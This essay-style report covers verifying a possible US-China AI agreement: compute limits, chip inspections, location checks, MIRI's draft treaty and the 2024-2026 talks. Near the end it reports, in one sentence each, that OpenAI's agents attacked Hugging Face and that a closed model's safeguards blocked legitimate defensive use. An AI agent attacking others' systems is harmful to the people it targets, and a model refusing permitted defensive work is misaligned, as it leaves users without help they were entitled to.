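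A limit on computing power would also weaken with time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project that needs 80,000 chips today would need 10,000 in two years, and a hidden site would be much easier to build. Limits on missile launchers did not weaken in this way. An AI agreement would have to lower its limits regularly or restrict research that makes training more efficient, and restrictions on research would be extremely hard to verify.

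### The main verification proposals

Researchers have suggested several ways to get round these difficulties. The most detailed survey is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, which deals with projects that use thousands of advanced chips. Of the six approaches it describes, one relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues want governments to use several at once, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to defeat the others. They concede that many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced a determined attacker.

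Inspectors can detect forbidden training by checking a surprisingly small sample of chips. Suppose a country has 100,000 registered chips, each with a tamper-proof record of its work, and uses 2,000 of them for forbidden training. An inspector who examines 150 chips at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 2,000. But this works only if the records are reliable and the forbidden training uses registered chips.

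Location checks deal with part of that problem. A trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than about 1,500 kilometres away. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act of 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location. Such checks could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia had gone to China, but not what it was being used for there.

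More ambitious designs would have the hardware enforce the rules. A secure processor attached to each chip could block training jobs above an agreed size. Both countries would have to trust that processor, but Chinese officials would suspect that an American one could be used to spy on them or shut down their chips. Chips already in use would not have the processor.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wanted an earlier red line than the one in MAIM, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that shows how strict an agreement to stop would have to be. It would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what outsiders think OpenAI used for GPT-4. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The arithmetic supports this low threshold, because at realistic efficiency 16 H100s perform about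 2 × 10²³ calculations a year and would take five years to reach the training limit. The draft would also ban some kinds of research. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed the less intrusive step of putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. They could see a model before its release and might notice if a company was breaking its promises, but they would know nothing about a government project that kept them out.

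| Method | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large data centres | What the chips are computing, and small sites |
| Chip registers and location checks | Registered chips that move or disappear | Smuggled chips, and the use of chips that stay put |
| Monitoring devices and rule-enforcing hardware | Forbidden training at declared sites | Undeclared sites and successful tampering |
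| Outside evaluators in companies | Dangerous models and broken promises | Projects that exclude the evaluators |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects with many staff | Small, loyal teams |

Together these methods would make a large secret project risky, because it would need chips, electricity and hundreds of people who all kept quiet. They would work much less well against a small project.

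How reliable verification must be depends on what a cheat could gain. Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, thought verification was adequate if it revealed any militarily important violation in time to respond. The superpowers could tolerate some uncertainty because a country with thousands of warheads gains little from hiding another fifty. If a lead of several months in AI is worth about as little, slow and imperfect inspections would be enough. But a government that believes such a lead would be decisive would demand nearly perfect inspections, and might well regard anything less as a trap.

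### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese diplomats have not yet reached any of these questions. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

The first concrete result came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no way to verify this, and it is hard to think of one. But they hardly needed one, since neither government wants a computer to start a nuclear war by mistake. The promise was easy to make because both sides would have kept to it anyway, and it did not change the competition between them.

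President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, reports in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* that he and China's leader discussed AI and agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. Fudan CGAIG (2026), an AI governance centre in Shanghai, thought the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue. The specialists whom Stanford's DigiChina project consulted for its *Forum* were more cautious about the new channels.

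### The September commitments

China and the US first held the dialogue in September, as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides. Trade talks are an odd setting for a security problem, because either government could hold up progress on AI safety, tariffs or chip controls to get its way on one of the others. But any serious bargain over AI would probably involve chips, and these are the officials who discuss them.

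During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments committed to hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The American wording appears in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives almost the same commitments for China. But the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese announcement says "artificial intelligence" throughout. The difference has no practical effect yet, but a treaty that limited one or the other would need to define it, as the trouble over the undefined term "heavy" missiles shows.

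People compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. These gaps matter more than they did for the hotline, because a leader who saw missiles on radar knew whom to call and what to ask. If AI agents attacked a Chinese company's computers, American officials might not know for days that the agents were American, and might not want to admit it once they did.

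Trump himself was unenthusiastic about rules. On the morning of the summit he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", claimed that China agreed, and added "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Hours later Xi stood beside him and spoke of keeping AI under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, concludes that American diplomacy did not fully match Trump's public position.

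### Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

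Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In Xinhua's Chinese-language account, Trump listed superintelligence among the fields for more cooperation, after farm products and energy. They also agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". "Strategic stability" is a term from nuclear strategy, but here it seems to cover the whole relationship, including drugs and trade.

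The main result for AI came out the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which is a far broader promise. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen's (2026) *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work.

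This goes further than the Lima statement because it covers more than nuclear weapons, but it is weaker because it rests on one official's account of a conversation. It would also be very hard to verify. To an outside observer, an officer who studies a target for an hour looks the same as one who approves a machine's list in five seconds. Unlike the promise about nuclear weapons, keeping this one might also slow a military down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them act faster than their enemies. He agreed with the presidents and warned that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

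Also on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. He worried that superintelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. The announcement was still a notable change for a president who had long argued that regulation would help China. The governments scheduled the next round of their dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

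Bessent said the competition would continue. He argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and he defended the new chip restrictions. He saw no contradiction between competing this way and the promise about human control.

### The 2026 proposals to slow down

None of these commitments would slow AI development. The most prominent proposal to do that came from inside the industry, in Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. Under the proposal, companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them, then coordinate the pace of development with each other, and governments would eventually cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according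 to the Indian news agency ANI.

Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Amodei wanted governments to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and finally a global alert system. Altman told the council that OpenAI had slowed its own work before and would do so again. Roytburg thinks Altman's statement undercuts the industry's usual claim that it cannot leave the race.

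The history of germ weapons shows a weakness in the order of Amodei's steps. Countries agree most easily to bans that nobody can check, and the Soviet Union signed a germ weapons ban while planning to break it. If countries banned the use of AI for biological weapons, a country's signature would likewise be poor evidence that it was complying. The ban would still be worth having, because it would give governments a reason to share safeguards against terrorists.

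Some politicians want to go much further. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay in which Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote MAIM and is now Meta's chief AI officer, found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly superior superintelligence.

The usual objection is that China could decline to pause, or could agree and then cheat. If China declined openly, Americans would know at once and could decide whether a pause was still worthwhile. If the American lead is seven months and Chinese companies did not slow down, a six-week pause would use up about a fifth of it. The United States could also make its offer conditional, as Warnke proposed with missiles, and resume development if China did nothing. Cheating is worse because the United States might hold back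 for a long time without knowing that it was alone.

China has reasons to decline a slowdown. Its leaders often speak of keeping AI under human control, but Xi did not offer to slow down in any of these meetings. In July 2026 China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, and it offers the organization to poorer countries as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Beijing could also see a slowdown, like Ferguson's détente, as a way to keep China behind.

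There are sceptics outside China too. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the council that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, his team used an open Chinese model for defence because the safeguards on closed American models blocked that use. He thinks the greater danger is that a few companies and countries will control AI. Roytburg adds that only a few rich companies could easily afford the extensive testing that Anthropic and OpenAI recommend. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that the industry does not need to slow down together.

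American companies could not easily agree on a pace even if they all wanted to, because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. The government would probably have to give them permission or impose the limit itself. Either would be much easier than a treaty, since American officials can inspect American data centres. American companies would also have to accept outside monitoring before anyone could credibly ask Chinese companies to accept it, so a domestic limit would help prepare for a treaty even if China were not yet interested.

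### The nearest Cold War stage

The present talks most resemble those that produced the hotline in June 1963. Both sides accept that they could stumble into a disaster, and they are arranging to warn each other. Bessent's plan to compare ways of testing models also resembles the 1958 meeting of experts in Geneva. But those experts were trying to find out whether anyone could verify a particular ban. American and Chinese officials have not named anything they might limit, so their experts do not yet know what they would have to verify.

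The test ban followed the hotline by less than two months because the negotiators had already spent five years on the technical arguments and because they left out the kind of testing they could not check. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a limit on the largest training runs at declared data centres, with smaller projects left alone. Even that would need monitoring devices that engineers have not finished, whereas in 1963 both governments already had the instruments they needed.

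The comparison with 1972 is weaker still. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had watched each other by satellite for about a decade, and each knew roughly what it was giving up. In AI, the United States and China are further apart in computing power than the superpowers were in missiles, but their models are much closer in quality. An agreement on limits would first have to settle whether to count computing power or model quality.
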